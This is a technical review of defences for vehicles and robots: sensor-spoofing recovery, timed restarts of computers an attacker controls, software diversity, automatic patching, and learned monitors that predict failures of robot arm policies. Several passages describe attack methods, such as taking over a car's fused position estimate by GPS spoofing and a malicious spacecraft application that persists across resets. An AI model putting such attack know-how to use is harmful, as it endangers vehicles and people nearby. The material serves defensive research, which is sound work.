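SpecGuard's 92% is not comparable with DeLorean's 94%. SpecGuard's threat model covers attacks on one sensor at a time, because its developers consider it hard to interfere with several sensors on a moving vehicle. DeLorean's average includes attacks on up to five sensor types, and its score for one type was 100%, by a measure that ignored mission rules. If SpecGuard's developers are right, the attacks for which DeLorean differs most clearly from PID-Piper are also the least likely.

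### Simulated attacks on real vehicles

Both systems also ran on real vehicles. DeLorean's average success on three drones and a rover was 92.5%, close to the simulated figure, and none crashed. All four vehicles succeeded every time with up to three sensor types under attack, and in 80% of missions when all five were attacked. The individual rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each comes from a small number of runs. SpecGuard complied with its mission rules in 90% of real-vehicle tests and recovered in more than 90%.

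These results are good evidence that the methods can run on small onboard computers and work with real motors and wind. DeLorean increased the processor's workload by 5.5% to 9.2% and needed about half a megabyte of memory. SpecGuard's overhead was at most about 15%.

Tests that falsify sensor readings in software are weaker evidence about real attacks. Dash and colleagues had no equipment for producing false physical signals in the DeLorean tests, so they changed the readings in software, for example by adding 5 to 50 metres to the GPS position. Quinonez and colleagues also falsified readings in software. This makes attacks repeatable, and it can be harsher than a real attack because every false reading gets through. But a real false signal may arrive in bursts, disturb several sensors slightly or make a receiver lose its signal altogether. A recovery method tested only on tidy errors may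 not handle these effects.

The DeLorean tests also had no obstacles and assumed that the attacker's range was at most 200 metres. A drone in an open field can drift a few metres while it recovers and soon leave that range. The same drift could cause a crash between buildings, and an attacker in a vehicle could follow the drone.

### Attacks without a good defence

The reviews of 2025 and 2026 find no general defence. Xiao and colleagues examine three features that people often expect to protect autonomous systems: feedback control, combining several sensors, and learned perception. Each helps in some cases. For example, a flight controller does not respond to most vibrations faster than about 5 cycles per second, even if they reach the gyroscope.

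Feedback and sensor fusion can also make an attack worse. Feedback turns a false reading into a real movement, so a camera stabiliser can end up shaking the camera. Fusion software gives more weight to whichever sensor seems most certain. One research team waited until a car's lidar and motion sensors were uncertain, which made GPS dominant, and then took over the combined estimate by spoofing GPS alone.

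Learned perception is harder to defend than position or speed measurements, because no equation predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Researchers therefore check whether its outputs are consistent. An object should not suddenly change class, and a solid one should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. Some of these defences work well against known attacks. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports one that reduced the average success rate of the lidar spoofing attacks tested to about 2.3%.

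Zhang and colleagues identify 12 kinds of attack that researchers have hardly studied, several of which work by passing a small error from one module to the next. They tried three on recorded driving data:

- They made the software alternate between labelling a nearby car as a car and as a motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the system stopped predicting its path.
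- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The software that combined it with the camera images then missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.
- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The prediction module then expected another vehicle to accelerate towards it.

The trials show that small errors can matter, but not that an attacker could produce them on a road, because the researchers inserted them directly into the software. DeLorean's diagnosis, which its developers tuned for drones and rovers, would treat an error of less than a metre as normal, since it allows jumps in position of 2.5 to 6.5 metres, depending on the vehicle and the direction.

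Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that combining lidar and camera data also fails against coordinated attacks on several kinds of sensor, and that training networks on hostile examples takes a lot of computing and protects only against particular attacks. Asking nearby vehicles for their readings helps only if some are in range. In tests on a small car, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri detected an attack that blinded its depth camera and had a trusted backup module take over, but a blinded camera is much easier to notice than one that shows a plausible false scene.

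All these defences also need a computer that the attacker does not control. An attacker who controls the computer can switch off the alarm, rewrite the saved states, or send commands straight to the motors. Residual tests can detect readings that malicious software has falsified, but Quinonez and colleagues require the test to run in a part of the system that the attacker cannot change. SpecGuard makes a similar assumption.

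## Restarting a computer that an attacker controls (2016 onwards)

Some attackers exploit a bug in a vehicle's software to run their own code on the computer that steers it, where they can also switch off the monitor. In *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018) call even the best detectors "impotent" against someone who can modify the running software. Voting among identical computers doesn't help either, because the same exploit works on all of them.

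NASA's core Flight System has flown on more than 40 of the agency's missions. All its applications share the same memory, and any of them can stop or restart any other. In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) added a malicious application to the system in a NASA simulator. It shut down an unrelated application, operated a device that wasn't its own, and filed log entries under another application's name. Once installed, it exploited no further bug, since every application has these powers.

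One remedy is to put the monitor where the attacker can't reach it. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) protects its check on a braking controller by running the check in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot alter. This is a form of hardware root of trust, a small protected component that the defence can rely on when everything else on the device is compromised. But the component must also be able to act without a request, because malware can intercept requests, as *GAROTA* (2021) points out. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) avoids this problem with a timer that restarts the device unless the timer regularly receives cryptographically protected "tickets", which the malware can't forge.

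### Restarting on a timer

Since the 1990s, engineers have restarted healthy servers on a schedule to clear out errors that build up in long-running programs. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, turned this into a defence that needs no attack detector. They assume that an attacker may take over the moment the computer connects to a network, and restart it before the attacker has time to cause an accident:

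1. A separate microcontroller runs a timer connected to the computer's restart pin. When the time is up, the computer restarts, whatever its software is doing.
2. The computer loads a clean copy of its software from read-only memory.
3. Its network and debugging connections stay off for a short interval, while a simple, verified fallback controller steadies the machine.
4. During that interval, the software calculates how long the machine would stay safe with an attacker in control, and sets the timer. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker can't extend it later.
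5. The computer turns its connections back on, and the main controller runs until the next restart.

If the machine is too close to danger for any setting to be safe, the fallback keeps control and the calculation starts again.

The motors go on obeying the last command they received while the computer restarts, and that command may be the attacker's. An attacker therefore has δ + T_r seconds to cause harm, where δ is the timer setting and T_r is the time a restart takes. Let Reach(x, t) be the set of all states the machine could be in after t seconds, starting from state x, under any commands its motors can carry out. A setting is safe if

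Reach(x, t) ∩ U = ∅ for all t from 0 to δ + T_r, and Reach(x, δ + T_r) ⊆ R,

where U is the set of unsafe states and R is the recoverable region, as in the Simplex design. The first part says that the attacker can't cause an accident before the restart finishes. The second ensures that the fallback can take over from there. Abdi and colleagues split this second part into two checks, because the region they can calculate is smaller than the true one. The fallback may take a moment to bring the machine into the calculated region, provided that it passes through no unsafe state on the way.

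The calculation needs a model of the machine and the limits of its motors, but no list of known attacks.

### A helicopter on a laboratory bench

Abdi and colleagues tried the method on a two-fan bench-top helicopter that had to avoid hitting the surface below. Its computer took 0.39 seconds to restart. The longest safe timer setting was 1.23 seconds, and the safe limit was shorter when the helicopter was low or descending.

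The cost is the time during which the main controller isn't running. If T_s is the length of the protected interval, the main controller's share of each cycle is

δ / (δ + T_s + T_r).

Even with no protected interval, the share could be at most 76% (1.23 / 1.62). The share averaged 64.3% over the helicopter's operating states, with more weight on the common ones.

The researchers then attacked the helicopter in three ways. They stopped the main controller, fed it false sensor values from inside the software, and, in the harshest test, switched off the fans as soon as each protected interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface, but in the harshest test it made no progress because it kept dropping and recovering. The method protects the machine and the people near it, but an attacker can still ruin the mission or steal data. The guarantee also assumes accurate sensor readings, so it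 doesn't hold if someone jams the sensors.

The same computer did far better with a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30°C. Even at full power, heaters take a long time to warm a room and its concrete floor, so the timer could run for up to 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three quarters). The main controller ran 99.9% of the time, even assuming a ten-second restart.

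### Inertia and faster restarts

Inertia makes these restarts possible. A moving vehicle keeps moving while its computer is off, and afterwards it can measure its speed and position again. *FIRED* (2017) contrasts this with an internet server, which has no inertia. Requests that arrive during a restart are lost unless someone sends them again. Inertia helps only if the restart is quick compared with the machine's motion, and a drone can tip over in well under a second.

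Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues (2019) met this problem with a real quadcopter when testing *YOLO*, a later version of the FIRED design. An ordinary reboot took about 1.5 seconds, and the quadcopter crashed very often. Setting up the software took most of that time, so they saved a snapshot of the memory just after set-up and restored it at each reset, which took 3 milliseconds. The quadcopter then flew almost normally with resets a second or more apart. At shorter intervals it began to wobble, and most of the change visible to observers came as the interval fell from one second to half a second. A motorcycle engine running without a load tolerated a 20-millisecond restart every 125 milliseconds.

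FIRED also estimates how computer downtime would affect a car's braking. If the computer were down for 100 milliseconds in every second, the car's deceleration would fall by about 9%. With the engine's timings, it would fall by about 13.8%, which would lengthen the stopping distance by about 16%.

Designers must also decide which data to restore from the snapshot. If the snapshot includes the drone's route, the operator can't change the route in flight, because the next reset would bring back the old one. Keeping the route outside the snapshot lets changes persist after a reset, including any an attacker has made.

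These tests give weaker assurance than those on the bench helicopter. Arroyo and colleagues chose reset intervals at which the machine stayed stable under its own controller, but did not calculate what an attacker could do between resets. Romagnoli and colleagues calculated this for a simulated quadcopter hovering in a space 4 metres wide. It could be left under hostile control for only 0.37 seconds, including 0.1 seconds to reload the software. Even that was safe only if protected hardware limited the roll and pitch torques to less than 7% of their normal maximum. The limit also applied to the legitimate controller, so the drone would have been sluggish even without an attack. The two quadcopters were different models, but the 0.37-second limit suggests that a reset every second is too slow to guarantee safety. *Software Rejuvenation for Safe Operation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later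 paper, ran the method with a widely used drone autopilot, again in simulation.

The restart may be avoidable. Hasan, who worked on the bench helicopter, lists slow restarts and the need for extra hardware as the method's drawbacks in *Securing Cyber-Physical Systems by Platform Reboot* (2021). In the follow-up design, the fallback controller sits in an isolated part of the processor and takes control before the deadline. This saves the restart time, but switching controllers doesn't by itself remove the attacker's code.

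### The same flaw after every restart

Restarting from a clean copy of the software doesn't remove the bug that let the attacker in. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their timing condition assumes that the attacker returns after every restart. Designs that restart often but don't meet the condition rely on each new attack probably failing. The risk accumulates, as it does when a controller keeps retrying rejected commands. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of causing damage in each one-second cycle, the cumulative chance reaches 45% after one minute and 95% after five. Frequent restarts can even increase the risk if a machine is easiest to attack just after it starts, because they keep returning it to that period.

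A careless restart can also bring back the attacker's changes. In the spacecraft simulation, the malicious application saved data in storage meant to survive resets, restarted the processor, and resumed its altered behaviour without further instructions. Vanlyssel and colleagues found that four other flight-software frameworks also lacked a complete way to return to a known good state, although one, KubOS, can restore a clean operating system.

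On small computers, flash memory gives some protection because it is slow to erase and rewrite. According to FIRED, an attacker needs about 210 milliseconds to erase the smallest block on the tested chips and another 460 to rewrite it. The engine's 125-millisecond restart cycle would interrupt this, but the quadcopter's one-second cycle leaves enough time. Keeping the clean copy in read-only memory, as on the bench helicopter, is much safer.

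### Varied software

Many exploits depend on knowing where things are in memory, so one defence is to change the software at each restart. Arroyo and colleagues gave the engine controller two versions of its code and switched between them at random whenever the program called a function. This made the software about 2.1 times slower, which the engine could tolerate. On the quadcopter, they changed only the "canaries" at each reset. These are random numbers stored next to important addresses in memory. An attacker who overwrites such an address usually overwrites the canary too, which the program can detect.

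To judge whether an attacker could keep up with the restarts, they took a published attack that works by guessing a program's memory layout. Its fastest run took 29 seconds on a desktop computer, and they estimate that it would take over four minutes on a typical vehicle chip, far longer than a second. But attacks on some bugs, such as an arithmetic overflow that flips a security decision, need no guessing and work at once. The experiments on real machines measured whether the machines stayed stable, so the evidence for the security benefit comes from estimates like this one.

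A newer approach replaces only the part of the software under attack. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides a vehicle's software into 12 to 26 parts and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a detector finds that an attacker has exploited a part, the matching network takes over its work. A typical exploit sends a message that is too long for the memory set aside for it. The network accepts only a fixed number of values, so such a message is unlikely to work against it.

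Chameleon was tested on four simulated vehicles and three real ones (two drones and a rover). Over five missions under attack, the vehicles finished an average of 7.8 metres from their destinations, compared with 48.2 metres for an earlier method that replaced the failed part with a default value. Anything over 10 metres counted as a failure. The average was 5.4 metres even without an attack, so most of the error came from imperfect imitation. Chameleon assumes that the detector works and that the attacker has not gained full control of the computer. A timed restart is designed for when both assumptions fail.

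### Replicas that take turns

Some machines, such as an airliner that is landing, can't be without a controller even for a few milliseconds. Arroyo and colleagues suggest using several computers and restarting them at different times, so that one is always running. Boeing adopted staggered restarts on the 787 after finding a software error that could reset all its flight control computers at once. This is good evidence that staggered restarts are practical on a real aircraft, but Boeing used them to prevent an accidental fault rather than an attack.

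Identical replicas share the same vulnerabilities, so one attack can defeat them all, which is a common-cause failure. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilient control systems, describes one way to avoid this, called BFT++. The backup computer receives the same inputs as the main one, but after a short delay. If a malicious message crashes the main computer, the backup can discard the message before processing it. The delay has to be longer than the time needed to notice the crash, but short enough that the backup's information isn't badly out of date. An exploit that takes over the main computer without crashing it could still reach the backup and infect it too.

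### Automatic patching

Only a repair removes the flaw. In 2009 Jeff Perkins, Martin Rinard and colleagues presented ClearView, a system that patches running programs without their source code or any human help. It observes normal use and learns rules that always hold, for instance that a certain number is never negative. When it detects an attack, it looks for rules that the attack broke, tries patches that enforce them, and keeps the one that works best. A hostile "red team" used ten exploits to attack a copy of the Firefox browser protected by ClearView. ClearView blocked all ten and produced successful patches for seven. The red team also tried to make it install a harmful patch, and failed.

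Language models have since made it practical to repair source code on a much larger scale. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws. Of the flaws the organisers had planted, the systems found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

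Both results concern ordinary software, and neither involved patching a vehicle or robot in operation. At one reset a second, a drone would reset 2,700 times in those 45 minutes, so it would need another defence until the patch was ready. A patch to a flight controller can also introduce a new fault, a risk the Deep Space 1 team declined to take. The clean copy is held in read-only memory so that an attacker can't alter it, which also prevents it from being patched. A vehicle that could install its own repairs would need a way to replace that copy, and its designers would have to protect this update mechanism as carefully as the restart timer.

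## Robots that predict their own failures (2016 onwards)

Even without an attacker or a broken part, a robot can fail because a learned component misreads an ordinary scene. The defences described so far give little warning of such failures, since the sensors work and the software is intact. Roboticists have therefore trained a second network to estimate when the learned component is likely to go wrong, a form of introspection.

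Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, tested failure prediction on a small drone that flew between trees using one forward-facing camera. Its vision software built a 3D map from the video, which a planner used to choose among 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long. To get training data, the researchers also recorded the flights with a stereo camera, which measures depth much more accurately, and built a second map from it. They then scored each of the 60,000 images by the share of paths that the single-camera map had correctly marked as clear or blocked, judged against the stereo map, so no images had to be labelled by hand. A separate neural network learned to predict poor scores from the raw images and the motion between them.

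In flight, the network gave each image a failure score from 0 to 1. If the score rose above 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways or vertically without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the score improved. The researchers chose this manoeuvre because fast rotation and bad exposure were known to spoil the map. The drone flew at 1.5 metres per second and covered more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in. It did better with introspection than without it, especially where the trees were dense. The network flagged overexposed images, sharp turns and open ground, which was new to it.

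Daftry and colleagues also compared the second network with the vision software's own estimate of its uncertainty. They ranked the test images by predicted reliability, discarded the worst and measured the error in the rest. The second network did better for all three depth-estimation methods. For the least accurate method, the software's own estimate was little better than chance.

### Choosing routes the robot can manage

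A prediction of failure is more useful if the robot can still choose another route. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a wheeled robot that maps its surroundings as places joined by paths, each with an expected travel time and a probability of failure. As the robot drives, one network marks the parts of the camera image where the robot's depth estimates are probably wrong, such as blank or reflective surfaces. Two more networks predict whether those errors are likely to leave the robot stuck or cause a crash, and the robot accepts a warning only if their predictions agree.

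The robot combines successive warnings about a path using log odds, where L = ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p:

L(new) = L(old) + ln(p / (1 − p)) − L(prior).

Here p is the probability of failure suggested by the latest images. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% prior for every path. If the images from one path suggest 30%, its estimate for that path rises to 30%. If a second set of images also suggests 30%, the estimate jumps to 95%, because each set suggests a much higher probability than the prior. The formula treats the two sets as independent evidence, so a network that misjudges the same wall twice can make the robot much too confident.

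In a test across a whole floor of a building, the robot completed all 20 tasks. A planner that learned only from its own past failures completed 16, because it had to fail on a path before it could learn to avoid it. In a smaller maze, the robot completed all 11 tasks and the planner completed 8. The failure predictions were right a little over 70% of the time, and the mistakes mostly involved hazards that looked very different from those in training.

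### Three warning signs that disagree

A monitor can look for low confidence, unfamiliar input or signs that the task is going to fail. People often treat these as the same thing, but a robot arm picking up a cup can show any one of them without the others:

| Situation | Low confidence | Unfamiliar input | Task likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup has two equally good places to grip | Yes | No | No |
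| The table has a new cloth, but the robot can still see the cup | No | Yes | No |
| The gripper closes on air, and the arm carries on as if it held the cup | No | No | Yes |

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) explains part of the disagreement by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model, for example when a network trained on outdoor scenes is used indoors. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, for example when a robot estimates depth from a camera image of deep shadow. A detector for unfamiliar input can detect epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, because a dark corner can be familiar and still impossible to interpret. More training on similar scenes won't remove aleatoric uncertainty.

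Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as the probability that the task will fail. A robot can have high uncertainty about an object that doesn't affect the task, or low uncertainty when it makes a small mistake that causes the rest of the task to fail.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all three signals in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, using simulated runs of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The table gives each signal's balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

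| Signal | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the chosen action (4 measures) | 49–51% | 49–53% |
| Unfamiliar input (5 methods) | 53–76% | 49–64% |
| Classifiers trained to predict failure (3 versions) | 67–85% | 69–83% |

The model's confidence in its next movement was useless for predicting failure. Unfamiliarity was a useful warning sign on known tasks but much less so on new ones, where successful runs look unfamiliar too. The classifiers did best because they had learned from examples of failure. Their main drawback is that the robot must be allowed to fail often enough to supply those examples.

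### Setting the alarm threshold

All these signals produce a score, and designers must choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction, which the underwater vehicle with the weak thruster used to reject unreliable estimates, can set this threshold with very few assumptions, using successful runs that were not used in training.

Suppose that designers have 50 successful runs and will accept false alarms in 5% of good runs. They record the highest failure score reached in each run and sort the 50 results. The threshold is the k-th smallest, where

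k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49.

Here n is the number of runs, α is the target false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new run's score exceeds the 49th smallest.

The reasoning depends only on rank. If the new run is also successful and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the scores are sorted. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th score as the threshold would raise this to 3/51, or 5.9%, above the 5% target. With fewer than 19 runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score cannot guarantee a probability of 5% or less.

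Designers use the highest score in each run because the monitor checks the robot many times, and a small chance of error at each check would add up over the run. Park and colleagues vary the threshold during the run, since some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others, but the 5% limit still applies to the whole run.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 50 runs that designers might have collected. For any one set, there is about a 28% chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5%. With more calibration runs, the true rate varies less from set to set.

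The method also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the 5% target but detect failures no better than chance. The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the statistics. If the robot moves to a room with different lighting, or its developers retrain the policy (the learned controller), every score may shift. The monitor might then interrupt half of the good runs or miss the bad ones, and the original calculation would not reveal either problem. Designers have to collect new successful runs under the new conditions, which they can do only after the change.

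### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can meet its false-alarm target even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises alarms in 5% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 good runs. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

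The problem arises because failures are rare, so it gets worse as robots improve. The same monitor would be right 92% of the time on a robot that failed in 39% of its runs. Most research tests resemble that case. The policies in the OpenVLA comparison failed about half the time, and Park and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. Good scores under those conditions don't show that a monitor would be tolerable on a reliable robot.

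In the 1% example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction needs at least 109 successful runs to set a threshold that strict. The stricter threshold would also miss more failures.

Landeg and Tambe (2026) measured this trade-off in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, using 2,772 simulated runs of a policy called π0.5, 135 of which failed. At a strict threshold, their monitor caught 80% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs, so about two thirds of its alarms were real. At a looser threshold, it caught 96% of the failures but raised false alarms in 6.1% of successful runs, so slightly more than half of its alarms were false.

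How much this matters depends on what the robot does next. If an alarm only makes the arm pause and look again, a few hundred unnecessary pauses may be acceptable. If it makes the robot call a person or abandon the job, operators will probably switch the monitor off.

### FAIL-Detect and SAFE

Two monitors from 2025 have become the usual baselines for robot arms. One is FAIL-Detect, which Chen Xu and colleagues designed for cases where no recordings of failures are available. It learns only from successful runs and treats departures from them as a warning. Its main score, LogpZO, comes from a network that converts familiar observations into ordinary random noise and unfamiliar ones into more extreme values. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold for the score at each moment of the run.

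SAFE, by Qiao Gu and colleagues, learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. A small network reads the internal features that a VLA has already computed while choosing its next movement, and estimates whether the run will fail. This adds almost no computing time. One such network can cover many tasks, because the features from different tasks have something in common when a run is failing.

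SAFE's training labels record only whether the whole run succeeded, so a run that went well until the robot dropped a carrot counts as a failure from the first step. One version of SAFE reduces this problem by giving later steps more weight. Park's method, Hide-and-Seek, tries to find the point where a run goes wrong. It trains the network so that the highest failure score in a failed run exceeds the highest in a successful run by a set margin. It also finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and trains the network to score the steps after that point higher than those before it. In simulation, this improved balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points over a version that applied the run's label to every step.

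A monitor can also judge an action before the robot takes it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one network to recognise failure in camera images and another to predict how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next movements. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present scene or the predicted one looks like a failure. To check that the prediction really used the proposed movements, the researchers replaced them with movements from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

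Both newer papers tested the older monitors on physical robots controlled by π0.5. The table gives balanced accuracy, and its last column is Hide-and-Seek for the first four rows and ReAP for the others.

| Real-robot test | FAIL-Detect's score | SAFE | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, tasks seen in training | 70% | 99% | 97% |
| Cubes, new tasks | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| Kitchen, tasks seen in training | 90% | 78% | 97% |
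| Kitchen, new tasks | 84% | 88% | 97% |
| Folding cloth | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Stacking plates | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Picking cubes | 63% | 68% | 80% |

The developers of rival methods ran these comparisons, so the last column probably overstates how well their own methods work. The spread within each column is more informative. SAFE's accuracy ranges from 68% to 99% depending on the task, and FAIL-Detect's from 63% to 90%, so a single published figure for either monitor would be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new task.

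Early warnings can be unreliable. In one of ReAP's simulated comparisons, a method based on the policy's uncertainty raised its first alarm after only 16% of a failing run, on average, because it raised alarms almost regardless of what was happening. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, where chance is 50%.

### Going back and trying again

The simplest response to an alarm is to undo the last few movements. Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack records the arm's actual positions. When a SAFE-like classifier predicts failure, the controller retraces that path, reopening the gripper if it passes the point where it grasped an object, and then returns control to the unchanged policy. The idea is that VLAs learn mainly from successful demonstrations, so they have learned little about how to act from an awkward position. Backing up returns the arm to a position more like those in the demonstrations.

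Backtrack was tested in simulation on ten long tasks with three policies. Runs with and without it had the same time limit, which included any time spent retracing. With Backtrack, the success rate rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, a small model, from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5, and from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST. On shorter tasks, where there was less to gain, some results were slightly worse with Backtrack. It also can't put a fallen object back where it was.

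Landeg and Tambe give a simple formula for when such a system helps. If F is the share of runs that would fail, S the share that would succeed, c the fraction of failures it rescues and b the fraction of successes it spoils, then

change in success rate = cF − bS.

On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times as often as it failed, so spoiling just 1% of the successes would lose more runs than rescuing every failure would gain. One version of Backtrack, with a low alarm threshold and long retreats, cut π0.5's success on the long tasks from 94.7% to 92.8%. With π0-FAST, the alarm sounded in 34% of runs although only 15% would have failed, so more than half of the interrupted runs would have succeeded anyway. Backtrack still helped because retracing a good run usually does little harm.

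### Comparing possible futures

*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares three options at regular intervals: continue, move the camera and query the policy again, or plan a new approach to the object. A learned model predicts the scene 64 control steps ahead for each option, and the robot takes the one with the most predicted progress. Because continuing is one of the options, the system needs no separate alarm or threshold to decide when to intervene.

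In simulation, the researchers hid the target behind a pillar or moved it 4 centimetres during the run. π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 60 disturbed runs alone and in 18 of 60 with ForkCast. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In undisturbed runs, ForkCast raised the number of successes from 16 to 23 out of 30. Always moving the camera reduced it to 11, which shows that a repair the robot doesn't need can make it fail more often.

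The researchers also tested an "oracle" that tried every option from the same simulated state and kept the best. It succeeded in 19 of the 60 disturbed runs, one more than ForkCast, so better predictions would add very little. The limit is that the robot has only two kinds of repair. On a physical two-armed robot, ForkCast improved success in all four settings, with 30 trials of each method per setting. Each decision takes about 1.4 seconds to calculate, plus the time to move the camera. That is fast enough for moving a sponge but too slow for catching something that has begun to fall.

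### Calling a separate recovery agent

Recovering from some failures takes a skill that the original policy doesn't have. If a ring catches on the tip of a peg, for example, the robot has to push it down, because trying to place it again won't help. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate recovery policy for these repairs. A vision-language model monitors the camera images, describes the repair needed, calls the recovery policy and then checks that the scene is ready for another attempt. If no known repair works, a person demonstrates one, and the system learns from it.

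Liu and colleagues tested four tasks on real robots, with 20 trials of each. The original policy succeeded in 19 of the 80 trials. After further training on runs and demonstrations collected by the system, it succeeded in 62, or 70 with the recovery skills switched on. Most of the improvement from 24% to 88% came from improving the policy itself. The recovery skills added the last 10 points, a difference of eight successes that could partly be luck. On one task, seven of the eight training runs in the first round needed human help, compared with none of the seven in the fourth.

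*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate corrective policy for each type of failure seen in simulation. An external vision-language model identifies the failure from five images taken 15 seconds apart and selects the matching policy, which adds corrections to the original policy's movements. Average success in simulation rose from 36.7% to 66.7% across three tasks. On a physical robot, the full system succeeded in 61.7% of trials, although the corrective policies had been trained only in simulation. If a failure matches none of the listed types, the original policy continues without correction.

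| Method | Test | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack | Simulation, long tasks, three policies | 61.0%, 94.7%, 85.3% | 68.4%, 96.3%, 92.4% |
| ForkCast | Simulation, disturbed runs | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| ReCoVLA | Simulation | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Recova | Real robots, after retraining | 77.5% | 87.5% |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the tasks and starting points differ, but none comes close to recovering from every failure. Backtrack, which needs the fewest resources, removed between 19% and 48% of failures on the long tasks. Recova removed 44% of the failures that remained after retraining, but it needed a recovery policy, a large vision-language model and human demonstrations.

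The methods also lack a proven fallback like the one in the Simplex architecture. Retracing a path is safe only if nothing has moved into it, and a learned recovery policy can fail like any other policy. The methods help robots finish more jobs, but a robot using them near people would still need a verified limit on its speed and force.

### How well policies recover on their own

Some policies recover without any monitor, for instance by reaching again for an object they have dropped. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, measured this on a cheap tabletop arm whose loose joints and imprecise motors cause plenty of mistakes. They compared three VLAs (π0.5, SmolVLA and Wall-X) with ACT, an older type of policy that learns by imitation and has no language pretraining. Each attempted four tasks 20 times, for a total of 320 runs. The recovery rate was

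successful recoveries / failure events during the runs.

A recovery counted if the policy restored a workable situation and went on with the task.

The models differed substantially in how well they recovered from mistakes, so their success rates alone didn't show how robust they were. A policy can have a high success rate because it rarely makes mistakes, yet be unable to recover when it does. This matters when choosing a policy to pair with Backtrack, which relies on the policy to do better on its second attempt.

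Unstable execution was the main source of failure for all four. The robots lost their grip or repeated the same motion without progress more often than they misunderstood the situation. Yu and Qiu averaged the figures for lost grip and repeated motion instead of adding them, so their execution figure understates the two problems' combined share of the failures. The more strongly pretrained VLAs generally outperformed ACT, but the ranking depended on the task.

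### Shared blind spots

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and Backtrack all read the features of the policy they monitor, so the monitor and the policy can fail together (a common-cause failure). If the policy's vision turns a glass door and an open doorway into the same internal features, no classifier reading those features can tell them apart, however much data it has. The same concern applies to language models that report on their own activations.

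Some of the evidence supports the objection. Daftry's second network, which saw only raw images, predicted failures better than the vision software's own confidence did, and the gap was widest when that software was poor. In ReAP's simulated tests on OpenVLA, a detector that used only the camera images had a balanced accuracy of 74%, against 69% for SAFE. When Liu and colleagues plotted the internal features of both models, OpenVLA's showed little separation between successful and failed runs, while the detector's put late images from failed runs on different tasks close together.

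Other results go against it. With the policy π0, SAFE reached 87% and ReAP's image detector 84%. In the Hide-and-Seek tests, the monitor that used OpenVLA's features scored 84%, compared with 71% for a general vision-language model that used the video. The first took a thousandth of a second per step, and the second took more than two seconds. In Backtrack's main simulated tests, only 29 of roughly 2,250 failed runs ended without an alarm. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the alarm also sounded in many good runs and could sound at any point in a run.

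These results are consistent with each other if there are two kinds of failure. In the first, the policy's internal features encode the problem, such as a slipped object, but the policy cannot recover because its training contained few such cases. A small classifier can detect these failures from the features. Loose grips and repeated motions, the most common problems on the SO-101 arm, could well be of this kind. In the second, the features do not encode the problem, so the monitor needs another source of information. The standard tests probably contain many more failures of the first kind, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a monitor can detect the second.

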